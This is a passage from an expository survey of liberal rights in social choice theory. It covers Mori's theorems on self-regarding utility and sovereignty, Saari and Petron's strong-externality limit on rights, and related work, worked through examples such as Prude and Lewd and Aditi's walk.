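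### Splitting a person's utility in two

Mori offers such a defence, based on the idea that each person should decide what affects only her. He starts from the full product. People and society rank lotteries, which assign probabilities to a finite number of social states. They rank them by expected utility, the average of the states' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Rankings of lotteries carry more information than rankings of states. For example, someone who prefers an even chance of x or z to the certainty of y reveals something about how strongly she feels.

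His main assumption about individuals is mutual independence. A person must be indifferent between two lotteries if each of her own possible worlds is equally likely under both, and so is each arrangement of everyone else's worlds. This means she cannot care how her own world is correlated with theirs.

The mothers from the earlier example illustrate mutual independence. Suppose a coin decides both where the mother sits and where Aditi is. In the first lottery, on heads the mother is in the garden and Aditi is at home, and on tails the mother is by the telephone and Aditi is out. In the second, on heads the mother is in the garden and Aditi is out, and on tails the mother is by the telephone and Aditi is at home. In both lotteries, the mother has a half chance of being in the garden and Aditi has a half chance of being out. The worried mother's expected value is −1.5 in both, so she is indifferent,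 as the condition requires. The expected value for the mother who waits for a call is −0.5 in the first and −1.5 in the second, so she violates the condition.

Mutual independence is a stronger condition than unconditional preference. Suppose a mother's utility is lower when she sits by the telephone than when she is in the garden, by 1 if Aditi is home and by 3 if Aditi is out. She always prefers the garden, so her preference is unconditional. But its strength depends on whether Aditi is home, so she is not indifferent between the two lotteries.

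The condition also excludes some concerns about fairness. If a woman and her brother each have a half chance of a prize, she may not mind whether they win or lose together, or whether exactly one of them wins. But she may still care how two other people's wins are correlated.

The decision theorist Peter Fishburn proved in 1965 that mutual independence holds exactly when a person's utility is a sum of two parts,

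u_i(w) = s_i(w_i) + o_i(everyone else's worlds).

Mori calls s_i the person's self-regarding utility and o_i her other-regarding utility. The reason is short. Let x and x* be two options in her own world, and let z and z* be two arrangements of the others' worlds. She must be indifferent between an even chance of (x, z) and (x*, z*) and an even chance of (x*, z) and (x, z*). So

u(x, z) + u(x*, z*) = u(x*, z) + u(x, z*),

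and therefore

u(x, z) = [u(x, z*) − u(x*, z*)] + u(x*, z).

If x* and z* stay fixed as reference points, the part in brackets depends only on x and the rest depends only on z.

### Individual sovereignty

Mori requires society to respect individual sovereignty. For any person i, if two lotteries give the arrangement of everyone else's worlds the same probabilities, society must rank the lotteries as i does. Under mutual independence, i's opinions about others can't affect that ranking, because o_i has the same expected value in both lotteries.

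Sen asks society to defer to a person over a single pair of states. Sovereignty covers every pair of lotteries in which only that person's prospects differ, so it also protects their choices about risk. In Mori's example, a car passenger and society agree that an injury is worse than no injury, but society may still make him wear a seat belt because it is more cautious than he is. Suppose he rates the discomfort of the belt at −1, and the belt prevents an injury with a probability of 1 in 2,000. If he rates the injury at −1,000, the expected loss from it is 0.5, so he would rather go without the belt. If society rates it at −4,000, the expected loss is 2, so society requires the belt. Mori counts this as paternalism, and sovereignty forbids it.

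Sovereignty includes Gibbard's first version of a right, which led to a contradiction in the shirt case. The contradiction can't arise here because the conformist and the non-conformist both violate mutual independence. Mutual independence removes Gibbard's conflict, and giving up the Pareto principle removes Sen's. Mori therefore restricts preferences as well as giving up the Pareto principle, although he presents his approach as an alternative to restricting them.

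### Theorem 1: only self-regarding utilities count

Mori's first theorem states that, if everyone satisfies mutual independence, society respects sovereignty exactly when its utility has the form

u_0(w) = a_1 s_1(w_1) + ... + a_n s_n(w_n), with every weight a_i positive.

In the first step of the proof, two lotteries give i's world the same probabilities and the others' worlds the same probabilities, and differ only in how i's world is correlated with the others'. By mutual independence, i is indifferent between them. The others' prospects are the same in both, so by sovereignty society is indifferent too. Society therefore satisfies mutual independence for each person i, and by Fishburn's result its utility splits into a part for i's world and a part for everybody else's.

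This holds for each person separately, and the splits can be combined by moving from a reference state to any other state one personal world at a time. Each change alters society's utility by an amount that depends only on the world that changed. Adding these amounts gives society's utility as a sum with one term per person.

If everyone else's world is fixed and only i's varies, sovereignty requires society to rank all lotteries over i's options as i does. Two utilities that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in their unit and zero point, so society's term for i must be a positive multiple of s_i plus a constant. The constant doesn't affect the ranking. Conversely, if society's utility has this form and two lotteries differ only in i's prospects, all the other terms cancel and society ranks the lotteries as i does.

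The sovereignty condition concerns only decisions that affect one person, such as the colour of her walls, but the theorem derived from it also applies to decisions that affect everybody, such as the tax system. In those decisions too, other people's opinions about a person's life can matter only by influencing the weights.

### The cost to unanimity

The example of Prude and Lewd shows what happens to the Pareto principle. Suppose each man has his own copy of the novel. Prude loses 1 if he reads it himself and 2 if Lewd reads it, while Lewd gains 1 if he reads it himself and 2 if Prude reads it. These numbers give each man the same ranking as before. Society gives Prude the weight a and Lewd the weight b.

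| | Prude's utility | Lewd's utility | Society's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Prude reads | −1 | 2 | −a |
| Only Lewd reads | −2 | 1 | b |
| Both read | −3 | 3 | b − a |

Whatever the weights are, society's best state is the one in which only Lewd reads and its worst is the one in which only Prude reads, yet both men prefer the worst state to the best one.

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed that if society ranks lotteries by expected utility and respects unanimous preferences (the Pareto principle), its utility must be a weighted sum of people's full utilities, including the parts that concern others. In the table, any such sum with positive weights puts "only Prude reads" above "only Lewd reads". Mori instead adds up only the self-regarding parts. He rejects even the weak Pareto principle, citing the many writers who find it less compelling when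 people have preferences about each other's lives. Sen objected to the principle only as a universal rule.

The two kinds of sum don't always conflict. Suppose everyone is benevolent and wants for others only what those others want for themselves, so that each person's full utility is a positive weighted sum of everybody's self-regarding utilities. The sum of the full utilities is then also a positive weighted sum of self-regarding utilities, so it respects both sovereignty and unanimity. Sovereignty conflicts with the Pareto principle only when some people wish others ill or want them to live in ways that those others don't want.

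### Theorem 2: opinions about others set the weights

Theorem 1 does not determine the weights. Mori proposes to take them from people's other-regarding preferences. Anyone who gives to one charity instead of another, or supports a policy that helps some people more than others, has already compared other people's gains.

For this purpose he assumes that each person has the benevolent kind of preferences just described, so i's utility is α_i1 s_1 + ... + α_in s_n with every α_ij positive. He admits that the assumption is strong. It requires everybody to care at least slightly about everybody else, and to take j's own attitude to risk when j's prospects are at stake, so Prude, Lewd and the worried mother don't satisfy it.

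The size of a single weight means nothing, because each s_j can have any unit. What matters is how a person trades one improvement against another. If i is indifferent between a certain improvement for k and a half chance of an improvement for j, then i's rate of substitution between j's improvement and k's is 2. Mori's method takes the geometric mean of everyone's rates, which is the nth root of their product. If three people have rates of 8, 1 and 1, society's rate is the cube root of 8, or 2. In terms of weights,

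a_j = (α_1j × α_2j × ... × α_nj)^(1/n).

An ordinary average would be inconsistent. The average of 8, 1 and 1 is 10/3. From k's side, the rates are 1/8, 1 and 1, which average 17/24. The two averages describe the same trade in opposite directions, so they should multiply to 1, but they multiply to about 2.4. The geometric means are 2 and 1/2, which do multiply to 1.

Mori's second theorem derives the method from three conditions when there are at least three people.

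- Independence of outside concerns: when a decision affects only the members of some group, society's ranking depends only on people's preferences about that group.
- Unanimity: if everyone has the same preferences, society has them too.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which preferences.

For example, under independence of outside concerns, if a pupil changes her mind about her own school, society's comparison of school assignments for two other pupils must not change. On this restricted set of preferences, independence and unanimity together imply sovereignty.

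By independence, society's rate between j and k depends only on individuals' rates between j and k. Rates also multiply. If j's improvement is worth twice k's, and k's is worth three times l's, then j's is worth six times l's, for society as well as for each individual. So the rule that combines individuals' rates into society's must turn products into products. Any list of individuals' rates is a product of lists in which only one person's rate differs from 1. By anonymity, a person whose rate is c contributes the same factor g(c) whoever she is. If everyone's rate is c, unanimity makes society's rate c, so g(c)^n = c and g(c) is the nth root of c. The argument needs the third person, l. For two people, Mori gives a family of other averages that also satisfy the conditions.

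The method responds sensibly to change. Suppose pupil j wants a school close to home and pupil k wants one with a particular programme. If j's family buys a car, and everyone then considers j's wish half as important relative to k's, its relative importance in the social preference halves too. The method is also immune to gerrymandering. If society first combines preferences within districts and then combines the districts' results, weighting each district by its size, the boundaries make no difference.

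### Three people and a policy that all of them want

The method has a cost, which Mori shows with an example of three people who give each other these weights:

| | Weight on person 1 | Weight on person 2 | Weight on person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/8 |
| Person 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Society | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Society's weights on persons 2 and 3 are each the cube root of 1 × 1 × 1/8, which is 1/2. No sum of the three people's full utilities has weights in the proportions 1, 1/2 and 1/2, so by Harsanyi's theorem society must violate the strong Pareto principle.

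For example, suppose a policy takes 17 units of self-regarding utility from person 1 and gives 16 units each to persons 2 and 3. Person 1's full utility rises by −17 + 16 + 16 = 15. Person 2's rises by −17 + 16 + 2 = 1, and so does person 3's. All three want the policy, but society's utility changes by −17 + 8 + 8 = −1, so society rejects it.

Sen's reason for overriding a unanimous preference does not apply here, because nobody is meddling or wants another person to live in a way that person would dislike. The failure comes from independence of outside concerns, which makes society compare persons 1 and 2 without regard to what person 3 has at stake. Person 3's indifference towards person 2 halves the value society puts on person 2's gain, although person 3 supports the policy for the sake of his own gain. Sovereignty does not cause the failure, since a plain sum of the three utilities would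 respect it and approve the policy. Relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's full utility to run from 0 to 1 and adds up the results, respects sovereignty, unanimity and anonymity and violates only independence of outside concerns. One may reasonably prefer it for that reason, at least where everyone is benevolent.

### Prejudice in the weights

Mori himself raises a serious objection. If society takes its weights from people's feelings about each other, the weights will reflect their prejudices. People could give less weight to others because of their race, gender or class, and someone with many friends or a large family would count for more than someone without. The same unfairness made Ann's claim to the allotment stronger than Ben's. Mori's method leaves the neighbours' wishes out of the sum, but they still affect the result through the weights.

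Under the geometric mean, if one person in a society of three gives somebody a millionth of the usual weight, the recipient's weight falls to a hundredth of the usual. An ordinary average would leave at least two thirds of it. One bigot matters much less in a large population, but if one person in ten gives a minority a millionth of the usual weight, the minority's weight falls to about a quarter, however large the population is.

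Mori answers that relative utilitarianism has the same problem, since it also uses preferences that may contain prejudice. He then suggests reading the second theorem as a metaphor for how existing political systems compare people's interests. On that reading, prejudice in the weights is a reason to have courts and a constitution, which respond less directly to people's preferences than a legislature does and can protect groups from the majority's dislike.

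That is a sensible view of courts, but it weakens the method as a standard of what society ought to do, since a society that needs courts to correct the weights has no reason to think those weights are right. Theorem 1 would allow other weights. Society could rescale each person's self-regarding utility to run from 0 to 1 and add up the results, so that nobody's opinion of anybody else counted. But this would violate unanimity. If everybody, including the healthy, thought that a sick person's needs should count double, society would still count them once.

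### Theorem 3: when outcomes can't be combined freely

The first two theorems assume the full product, in which every combination of personal worlds is possible. But school places and budgets are limited, so Mori asks what sovereignty still implies when only some combinations are possible.

In his example, three people must share out houses a, b and c, one each. Nobody's house can change unless someone else's does too, so no two possible states differ in only one person's world. Sovereignty applies only when one person's prospects differ and everyone else's stay the same, so here it places no restriction on society.

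It is also impossible to tell from people's preferences what they want for themselves. Suppose the first person's utility is 2 when she has house a, 1 when she has b and 0 when she has c. She may value the houses at 2, 1 and 0 and not care where the others live. Or she may value them at 0, 1 and 2, and have feelings about where the others live that add 2 when she has a and subtract 2 when she has c. Both accounts fit her preferences, because the others' houses always determine hers.

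One spare house changes this. If two people live in a and b, and c is empty, they can swap houses in three moves, with the first person going to c, the second to a, and then the first to b. Each move changes only one person's house. Mori calls a set of states connected if one can get from any state to any other by changing one person's world at a time without passing through an impossible state. By his third theorem, the conclusion of Theorem 1 holds for any connected set, so society's utility must again be a positive weighted sum of self-regarding utilities.

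The case of the single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* is connected, although it lacks the full product. "Nobody reads" differs from "Prude reads" only in Prude's world, and from "Lewd reads" only in Lewd's. Society must therefore rank "Lewd reads" first, "nobody reads" second and "Prude reads" last, whatever the weights. Suzumura's liberal relied on the same ranking, but here it follows without assuming that anyone is a liberal.

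Mori also describes sets of states in between, where everyone's self-regarding utility is well defined but one-person changes don't connect all the states. The states then fall into separate groups, and society may favour every state in one group by the same amount, however large. This never affects a decision that belongs to one person, because any two lotteries that sovereignty compares give the group the same total probability.

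These distinctions affect real allocation problems. A school system with exactly as many places as pupils is like the three houses, while a system is connected if it has a spare place or if leaving a pupil without one counts as a possible outcome. Matching two partners changes both their worlds at once, so if partners may care about what happens to each other, sovereignty again imposes no constraint. If the only other people they may care about are on their own side of the market, for instance if workers care about other workers but not about firms, the set of states is connected as long as people can remain unmatched.

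With 1,000 pupils and 1,000 places, society may follow any opinions it likes about who goes where, but with 1,001 places it must disregard all of them except in setting the weights. It is hard to believe that one extra place, which gives each pupil only a little more room to choose, should decide whether a whole town's opinions count. Someone who finds sovereignty convincing for bedroom walls could fairly say that a school place was never a private matter, since a pupil who takes one usually keeps somebody else out.

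### Theorem 4: when people disagree about the chances

So far everyone has known the probabilities. When people have their own beliefs, two of them may each think that a decision is theirs alone. In Mori's example there are three possible events. A woman thinks their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and a man thinks they are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The first plan gives her what she wants in the first two events and him what he wants only in the first. The second gives her what she wants only in the third event and him what he wants in the last two. By her beliefs, her chance is 3/4 under the first plan and 1/4 under the second, while his is 1/2 either way. By his beliefs, his chance is 1/4 under the first plan and 3/4 under the second, while hers is 1/2 either way. Each thinks that only their own prospects are at stake, and they want different plans, so society can't defer to both. Mori therefore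 limits sovereignty to plans whose probabilities everyone agrees on. If at least one person cares about her own outcome in some case, society's utility must again be a positive weighted sum of self-regarding utilities. Society's beliefs must be a weighted combination of individuals' beliefs, with weights that add up to 1, though some may be negative.

### Keeping unanimity instead

Eden and Piacquadio (2025), in *The Ethical Mirror*, instead keep the Pareto principle and find that society's preferences must then closely mirror people's ethical views. If people dislike income inequality among strangers, this puts tight bounds on how much inequality society may accept. If people are paternalistic about each other's choices, society must be paternalistic too.

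In their model, as Mori describes it, each person's utility is the sum of a self-regarding part, which depends on her own consumption, and an other-regarding part, which depends on everyone's consumption. Any social ranking that rises with each person's utility depends almost entirely on the other-regarding parts. So a society largely ignores what people want for themselves if it respects unanimity, and what they want for others if it respects sovereignty.

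Many people's small concerns can together outweigh one person's large concern. Suppose a million people each care a thousandth as much about a stranger's safety as about their own, and society adds up their utilities. The preferences of others about whether one passenger should wear a seat belt then weigh about 1,000 times as much as the passenger's own. Surveys suggest that such concern is substantial in total, even if it is tiny for each stranger. In a study of Greensboro, North Carolina, that Bergstrom describes, people said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as for themselves alone. The answers were hypothetical, so people may have exaggerated their generosity.

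This is a strong argument against the Pareto principle for anyone who believes in private spheres, and it applies much more broadly than Sen's. Sen's conflict requires particular rankings, such as Prude's and Lewd's, but here ordinary concern for strangers is enough to make a person's own wishes almost irrelevant to decisions about her life.

Mori acknowledges that readers who want other-regarding preferences to count may take Theorem 1 as a reason to reject sovereignty. His paper opens with a wealthy person who supports a more progressive tax because she thinks it fair. Under sovereignty, society counts her loss of consumption but ignores her support for the tax, just as it ignores a poor man's belief that the tax is theft. Even if everybody hated inequality among strangers, society's only possible reason to reduce it would be that an extra pound is worth more to the poor than to the rich.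 Many people who would let you choose the colour of your own walls would reject sovereignty for this reason, because they regard a view about fair taxation as a contribution to public debate and not as interference in someone's life.

Mori also assumes that society has a single ranking of all lotteries, based on expected utility. Whether respecting people's sovereignty over their own walls means ignoring opinions about fair taxes depends on this assumption, which extends sovereignty from decisions about one person's walls to decisions about everyone's taxes. On Nozick's view of rights, society doesn't need to rank the colours of your walls, and it can still count opinions about fairness when it sets taxes.

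## The view that effects on others set the limits of a private sphere

Gibbard, Nozick and Mori first define what belongs to each person, then ask how much society should take everyone else into account. Another view starts with the effects of an act, so a choice is private only if it does little or no harm to other people. This means nobody can list private matters in advance, because the same act may be private in one household but not in another.

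Parikh illustrates this with Sen's own example, whether you sleep on your back or on your belly. If you snore only on your back, your wife, who sleeps beside you, cares which you choose. If you are in hospital with an injury that will heal only if you sleep on your belly, your nurse cares too. But your wife loses sleep, while the nurse is presumably concerned mostly for you. If that concern counts as an effect on the nurse, she may overrule you for your own good, which is far from what Mill wanted.

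### Strong opposition

Saari and Petron propose a limit based on the strength of other people's preferences. They measure the strength of a preference by the number of states that a person ranks between the two options. If your neighbour ranks five states A, B, C, D, E from best to worst, his preference for B over C has strength 0 and his preference for A over E has strength 3. Economists call an effect on people who had no part in a decision an externality. A decisive person's choice of X over Y creates a strong negative externality if somebody else prefers Y to X with a strength of at least 1. Under Saari and Petron's condition, a person stays decisive over a pair only if her choice creates no strong negative externality for anyone.

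With one copy of the novel, both men fail this test. Prude ranks "Prude reads" between "nobody reads" and "Lewd reads", so his opposition to Lewd reading it is strong. Lewd ranks "Lewd reads" between "Prude reads" and "nobody reads", so his opposition to Prude not reading it is also strong. Both men therefore lose the right to decide whether they read it. The Pareto principle still excludes "Lewd reads", so society can either let nobody read the book or make Prude read it.

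Saari and Petron prove that under their condition the remaining private choices and the unanimous preferences never form a cycle. The argument is simplest for a person who has no ties in her ranking and is decisive somewhere in a cycle. Going around the cycle from each state to the one it beats, she moves down her own ranking where she agrees with society and up where she disagrees. If all her disagreements were weak, each would move her up exactly one place. Starting from her lowest-ranked state in the cycle, she would climb one place at a time and could not move down until the cycle closed, because she would already have visited every place below her. She would therefore agree with society only once. But she agrees at least twice, over her own choice and over the unanimous preference, so at least one of her disagreements is strong.

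The argument relies on the unanimous preference, and a cycle can arise without one. Suppose that three people rank the states x, y and z in the orders xzy, yxz and zyx, from best to worst, and that the first is decisive over x and y, the second over y and z, and the third over z and x. Then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. Every objection is weak, so the condition does not break this cycle. A cycle in which each person decides only one pair cannot arise when each right covers only the holder's own world. Anyone whose world changes along the cycle has to change it back, so she makes at least two of the choices.

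Saari and Petron see in Sen's cycles a dysfunctional society in which everyone suffers from what someone else does, while most writers treat the cycles as a conflict over the right to decide one's own affairs. Saari and Petron suggest paying more attention to the rights of the victims. They likewise read Mill's circle as excluding any act that creates victims.

### Meddlers, bystanders and ties

In *Sen cycles and externalities*, Piggins and Salerno (2016) trace the idea of a strong preference to a 1957 book by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa and a 1975 paper by Blau. Blau was interested in meddlers, people who oppose somebody else's private choice more strongly than they hold their preference about their own. A and B are both meddlers in the four-state profile from Sen's proof. A ranks the states w, x, y, z from best to worst and is decisive over x and y. B ranks them y, z, w, x and is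 decisive over z and w. A's own pair, x and y, falls between w and z in her ranking, so she would give up her own choice to stop B's. B's own pair likewise falls between y and x in his ranking.

With two people the conflict always takes this form. A must prefer x to y for her right to matter, and the two unanimous preferences put w above x and y above z, so she ranks them w, x, y, z from best to worst. The same steps give B's ranking. No cycle arises if at least one of them does not meddle in the other's private matters.

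Saari and Petron's condition can remove a right even when the rights and unanimous preferences don't conflict. Suppose that Lewd stops caring about Prude's education and ranks "Lewd reads" first, "nobody reads" second and "Prude reads" last. Society can then rank the states as Lewd does without violating either man's right or a unanimous preference. But Prude still objects strongly to Lewd's reading, so Lewd loses his right to read. A society that regarded meddling as the fault could suspend Prude's right instead.

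In the shirt case the condition removes three of the four rights. The non-conformist keeps only his right to wear white when the conformist is in blue, because the conformist ranks the two states he is choosing between next to each other. Saari and Petron concede that breaking a cycle takes only one reversal, although at least two choices in it cause strong externalities. They suggest that society might choose which one to reverse by counting the people each choice affects.

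They also state that every member of society suffers a strong negative externality in every such cycle. Piggins and Salerno show that this holds only for people who are decisive somewhere in the cycle. For example, a librarian with no rights over the book might rank "Prude reads" first, "nobody reads" second and "Lewd reads" last, so that she dislikes both men's choices, but only weakly.

Ties do more damage. In an example of Piggins and Salerno's, four people rank five states, with an equals sign marking a tie:

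| Person | Ranking, best first | Own choice |
|---|---|---|
| i | x, y = z, w, v | x over y |
| j | y, v = x, z, w | v over w |
| k | y = w, v = z = x | w over z |
| l | z, x = y = w, v | z over x |

All four prefer y to v, so society has the cycle x, y, v, w, z, x. But nobody strongly opposes any of the four private choices, so each person may stay decisive and the contradiction remains. Piggins and Salerno prove that when ties are possible, every decisive person in a cycle suffers either one strong negative externality or at least two weak ones. A society could still prevent every cycle by also forbidding choices that together impose two weak externalities on the same person, but this would take away more rights.

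### Why some coordination is necessary

Saari and Petron argue that any solution will have to restrict private choices in some such way. Suppose one person chooses a number x with the consequence x², and another chooses y with the consequence y³. Each can choose freely until someone requires that x² + y³ not exceed 1. If the first person then chooses x = 1, the second cannot choose a positive number. Sen's demand that society's ranking contain no cycle works in the same way. Each choice is unobjectionable by itself, but the demand links them, so people have to coordinate.

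The coordination need not come from a law, because everyone who is decisive in one of Sen's cycles can hurt somebody else who is decisive in it, so people can retaliate. Saari, in the supplementary notes to *From Arrow's Theorem to "Dark Matter"*, gives a game in which two players get 5 each if both show restraint and 1 each if neither does. If only one does, that player gets −1 and the other gets 7. Suppose they play repeatedly and use tit-for-tat, each copying what the other did last time. A player who abandons restraint for one round gains 2 in that round but loses 6 in the next. Restraint is therefore worthwhile if she values the next round at least a third as much as the present one.

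Smokers in the restaurants of the 1980s had no reason to hold back, because non-smokers could not retaliate. Once non-smokers gained some power, claims and counterclaims followed, and Saari and Petron suggest that Sen's cycles may describe such a transition. But retaliation doesn't always favour liberty. If Prude and Lewd each have a copy of every new novel, tit-for-tat sustains the outcome in which only Prude reads, which both prefer to the result of their free choices.

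### Options that nobody else minds

The strictest version of the view lets a person decide only when no one else is affected at all. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, studies this version for plans whose results depend on unknown circumstances, such as the weather. For each person i, Nakamura assumes there are two outcomes between which i has a preference and everyone else is indifferent. Outcomes are points in a space, and i's own plans are those whose results all lie on the line through these two points. Everyone else then has the same utility under all of i's plans, whatever the circumstances. Nakamura's Liberalism condition requires society to rank one of these plans at least as high as another whenever i does.

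Nakamura's example is the colour of person i's shirt. Under the formal definition, the colour belongs to i's private sphere only if nobody else cares about it, so the conformist's shirt colour is outside her private sphere if the non-conformist cares about it.

People in this model may be unsure of the probabilities. For each probability distribution p, a person has a number c(p), which is 0 for the distributions she finds most plausible and positive for the others. She ranks plan f at least as high as plan g if, for every p,

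(expected utility of f under p) + c(p) ≥ (expected utility of g under p).

Her c(p) is thus the shortfall that she will tolerate under p, and it is larger the less seriously she takes p. Nakamura combines Liberalism with a mild Pareto principle that applies only to outcomes that are certain. The two hold together exactly when society's utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities plus a constant, with no negative weights, and

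c_0(p) ≥ a_i c_i(p) for every person i and every p,

where c_0 belongs to society and a_i is i's weight.

Society too must find at least one distribution most plausible, so c_0 must be 0 somewhere. Suppose that Ann finds a 50% chance of rain most plausible and Ben 51%, with c(p) = (p − 0.5)² for her and (p − 0.51)² for him. At every p at least one of these numbers is positive, so c_0 could not be 0 anywhere if both people had positive weights. One of them must therefore have a weight of 0. Society can then satisfy Liberalism towards that person only trivially, by being indifferent among all of his or her private plans.

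So Ann's and Ben's spheres can clash even when neither affects the other, because society uses a single opinion about the weather to rank both people's plans. Mori avoids the clash by limiting sovereignty to plans whose probabilities everyone agrees on. If a right is instead control over one's own part of the outcome, Ann and Ben can each decide whether to take an umbrella based on their own forecast, and society needs no forecast.

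### The car and the gun

Few acts leave everyone else's utility unchanged, so most people who hold this view allow some weighing. Parikh would accept a sharp gain for one person even if another loses slightly, and his own example of a harmful capability is a good test of this idea.

Sona bought a car for $500 and offers it for $600 to Ravi, who values it at $900. If they trade, Ravi gains 300 and Sona gains 100, which Parikh writes as (300, 100). If they don't, both get 0. Then Ravi acquires a gun and threatens Sona to make her hand over the car for nothing. If she does, the payoffs are (900, −500), and if she refuses, they are (0, −1,000). Sona does better by giving in, and Ravi does better by threatening her than by buying the car.

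The payoffs total 400 with either the sale or the threat, since the threat only moves $600 from Sona to Ravi. Judging by the total therefore gives no reason to prefer the sale. Weighing a sharp gain against a mild loss can give an even worse answer. If Sona is rich and Ravi is poor, the reasoning that favoured taking $100 from a rich woman for a poor man also favours the robbery.

The test of strength does better here. Sona ranks the sale first, no deal second and losing the car third, so the threat imposes a strong negative externality on her. The test uses only her ranking, so Ravi's poverty does not affect the result.

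Parikh's own remedy is legal punishment. The sale is again the better choice for Ravi if the threat is worth less than 300 to him on average after punishment, so the expected punishment must exceed 600. If the police catch one robber in four, and Ravi keeps the car either way, the penalty must exceed 2,400. Such a law reduces what Ravi can do, and Parikh openly treats this as a trade-off in which one person's loss is another's gain.

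### Small effects on many people

Parikh also warns against treating a small effect as no effect. A beer advertisement in a subway station changes each passenger's behaviour very little, yet the company pays for it because so many passengers see it. On a common pasture, each herder gains a little by adding an animal, but the community loses a great deal when they all do.

It is easy to misjudge how small an effect is. Parikh considers the harm that one person does by voting without being entitled to, which is the harm of a bad result multiplied by the chance that a single vote decides it. If each of 44,000 voters is equally likely to vote either way, the chance of an exact tie is about 1 in 260, which is far from negligible when the harm is serious enough. Parikh puts the chance at less than 0.75 to the power of 11,000, which is effectively zero, because his formula is 1 divided by the number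 of ways to split the voters into equal halves.

A limit on each separate act misses harms that add up over many acts. Suppose 1,000 households each light a bonfire, and each fire does you 0.01 units of harm. No single fire would trouble a reasonable judge, but together they do you 10 units of harm. Adding up the effects captures this harm, but it also counts your neighbours' feelings about your pink walls. Those feelings can outweigh your own, just as strangers' concern could outweigh a passenger's wishes about his seat belt.

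### What counts as harm

Rankings alone don't allow such sums, so comparing strengths of preference between people requires an added assumption. *Intensinist Social Welfare and Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations* (2020) uses an explicit criterion of this kind. If two people want the same one of two items, an efficient allocation gives it to the person who prefers it more. Applying this criterion takes information that rankings don't contain.

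Saari and Petron's measure counts places within one person's ranking, so it needs no comparison between people. But its result depends on how much detail the states include. Aditi's worried mother prefers sitting in the garden with Aditi at home to sitting by the telephone with Aditi at home, and prefers either to sitting in the garden with Aditi out. Her opposition to the walk is strong because the telephone state lies between the two garden states. If the garden is the only place where she can sit, no state lies between them, so her opposition is weak and Aditi may go, even though the mother is just as worried.

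Your neighbour's dislike of your walls raises the same problem. Suppose he wants them white, wants the new park benches green, and cares more about the walls. He ranks white walls with green benches first, then white with brown, pink with green, and pink with brown. Whenever two of these states differ only in your walls, another ranks between them, so his opposition counts as strong and you lose the choice. If he settles every comparison by the most important matter on which two states differ, your walls remain yours only if they come last among all the things he cares about. A complete description of society includes a great many things, so almost any dislike will count as strong. Saari and Petron mention that one could use numerical strengths of preference instead, which would avoid this problem but bring back the need to compare those strengths between people.

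Sen's "empty box" objection to Hillinger and Lapham doesn't quite apply to a threshold of strength, because a person whose choice meets only weak opposition still gets her way, even if everyone else opposes it. How much this protects her depends on where society sets the threshold, and a threshold of one intervening state is very low.

Everyday practice suggests a better limit, one that depends on how strongly others object. Saari and Petron point to noise laws, which limit how loudly people may play music in public but take effect only if somebody complains. Complaining takes time and is somewhat embarrassing, so a complaint is evidence that the noise matters to the complainer. Most people who dislike their neighbour's walls would not bother to complain. The evidence is imperfect, since a busybody may enjoy complaining and a frightened neighbour may not dare to. Saari and Petron's other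 example is the colour of a shirt, which is normally the wearer's own affair. In some large cities, certain colours signal support for a gang, and a rival gang's reaction can be lethal. The opposition here is clearly strong, but many people would say that it gives society a reason to restrain the rival gang, not the wearer.

That judgement depends on the reason for the opposition as well as its strength. On Green's reading of Mill, disapproval counts only when it is connected with the objector's interests. The wife of the man who snores has a claim because she loses sleep, but a neighbour who merely hates pink does not. The nurse who wants her patient to recover has no claim either, unless his recovery also serves some interest of her own. Green notes that people can accept Mill's principle and still disagree about particular cases, because they have different views of what a person's interests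 are.

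## How to count a mother's worry

When Aditi walks to the ice cream shop, she gains 5 and her worried mother loses 2. Whether the walk is private depends on where one records the worry. Parikh introduces separate personal worlds by supposing that "we focus only on the pleasure to Aditi", which leaves the worry out of his model. A model that includes the worry can record it in either of two places.

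One option, the feeling model, puts the worry in the mother's own world. She can be calm or worried, just as Aditi can be at home or out, and Aditi's walk takes society from (home, calm) to (out, worried). Each woman's value depends only on her own entry, so utility is self-regarding. But Aditi's walk changes both women's worlds, so separate action fails.

The worry can also be counted in the mother's opinion of Aditi's world, as with the worried mother who could sit in the garden or by the telephone. In this model, each person can still act separately, but the mother's utility does not depend only on her own affairs.

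The snorer's wife in Parikh's sleeping examples fits the feeling model, and the nurse fits the preference model if she loses nothing herself.

### Five answers for Aditi

The table applies each of the five views to both models. It is a worked example, not a published result.

| View | Feeling model | Preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Sen: each person is decisive over some private pair | The pair is private to neither woman | Aditi goes |
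| Gibbard: each person is decisive over her own world | No right covers the walk | Aditi goes |
| Nozick and Sugden: a right is control over one's own part of the outcome | Aditi goes if society permits the walk | The same |
| Mori: only self-regarding utility counts | The weights decide | Aditi goes |
| Saari and Petron: strong effects on others limit a right | Aditi goes if there are only two states | The same |

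In the preference model, the walk is the kind of private choice that Sen wanted to protect, and the Pareto principle doesn't apply because the two women disagree. In the feeling model, the states also differ in the mother's life. Sen's formal condition would still let society make Aditi decisive over them, but it would also let society make her mother decisive. If both were decisive, their rights would conflict directly.

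Gibbard's rights cover only pairs that differ in one person's world, so Aditi has no such right in the feeling model. In the preference model, even his weaker versions of the right protect her. Her wish to go out is unconditional, and her right does not lapse, because her mother can only choose where to sit, which doesn't matter to Aditi.

Theorists who restrict preferences have more trouble with the preference model. Hammond's restriction excludes this mother because she cares what happens in her daughter Aditi's sphere. Dougherty and Edward's stronger condition also excludes her if she can choose her seat, because she would rather sit by the telephone with Aditi at home (−1) than in the garden with Aditi out (−2). She can meet both conditions under the feeling model, but only because that model puts the walk outside Aditi's sphere.

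If rights are game forms, Aditi has the same permitted strategies in each model, and the models differ only in whose world contains the worry when she has gone out. If (home, calm) and (out, worried) are the only possible states, Aditi's right to be out and a right for her mother to be calm can't both hold, though the feeling model makes it tempting to grant the mother that right. Two men likewise can't both have a right to read one copy of a novel.

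The contrast is sharpest under Mori's sovereignty, which leads society to add up weighted self-regarding utilities. If a is Aditi's weight and m is her mother's, the walk changes society's utility by

feeling model: 5a − 2m

preference model: 5a

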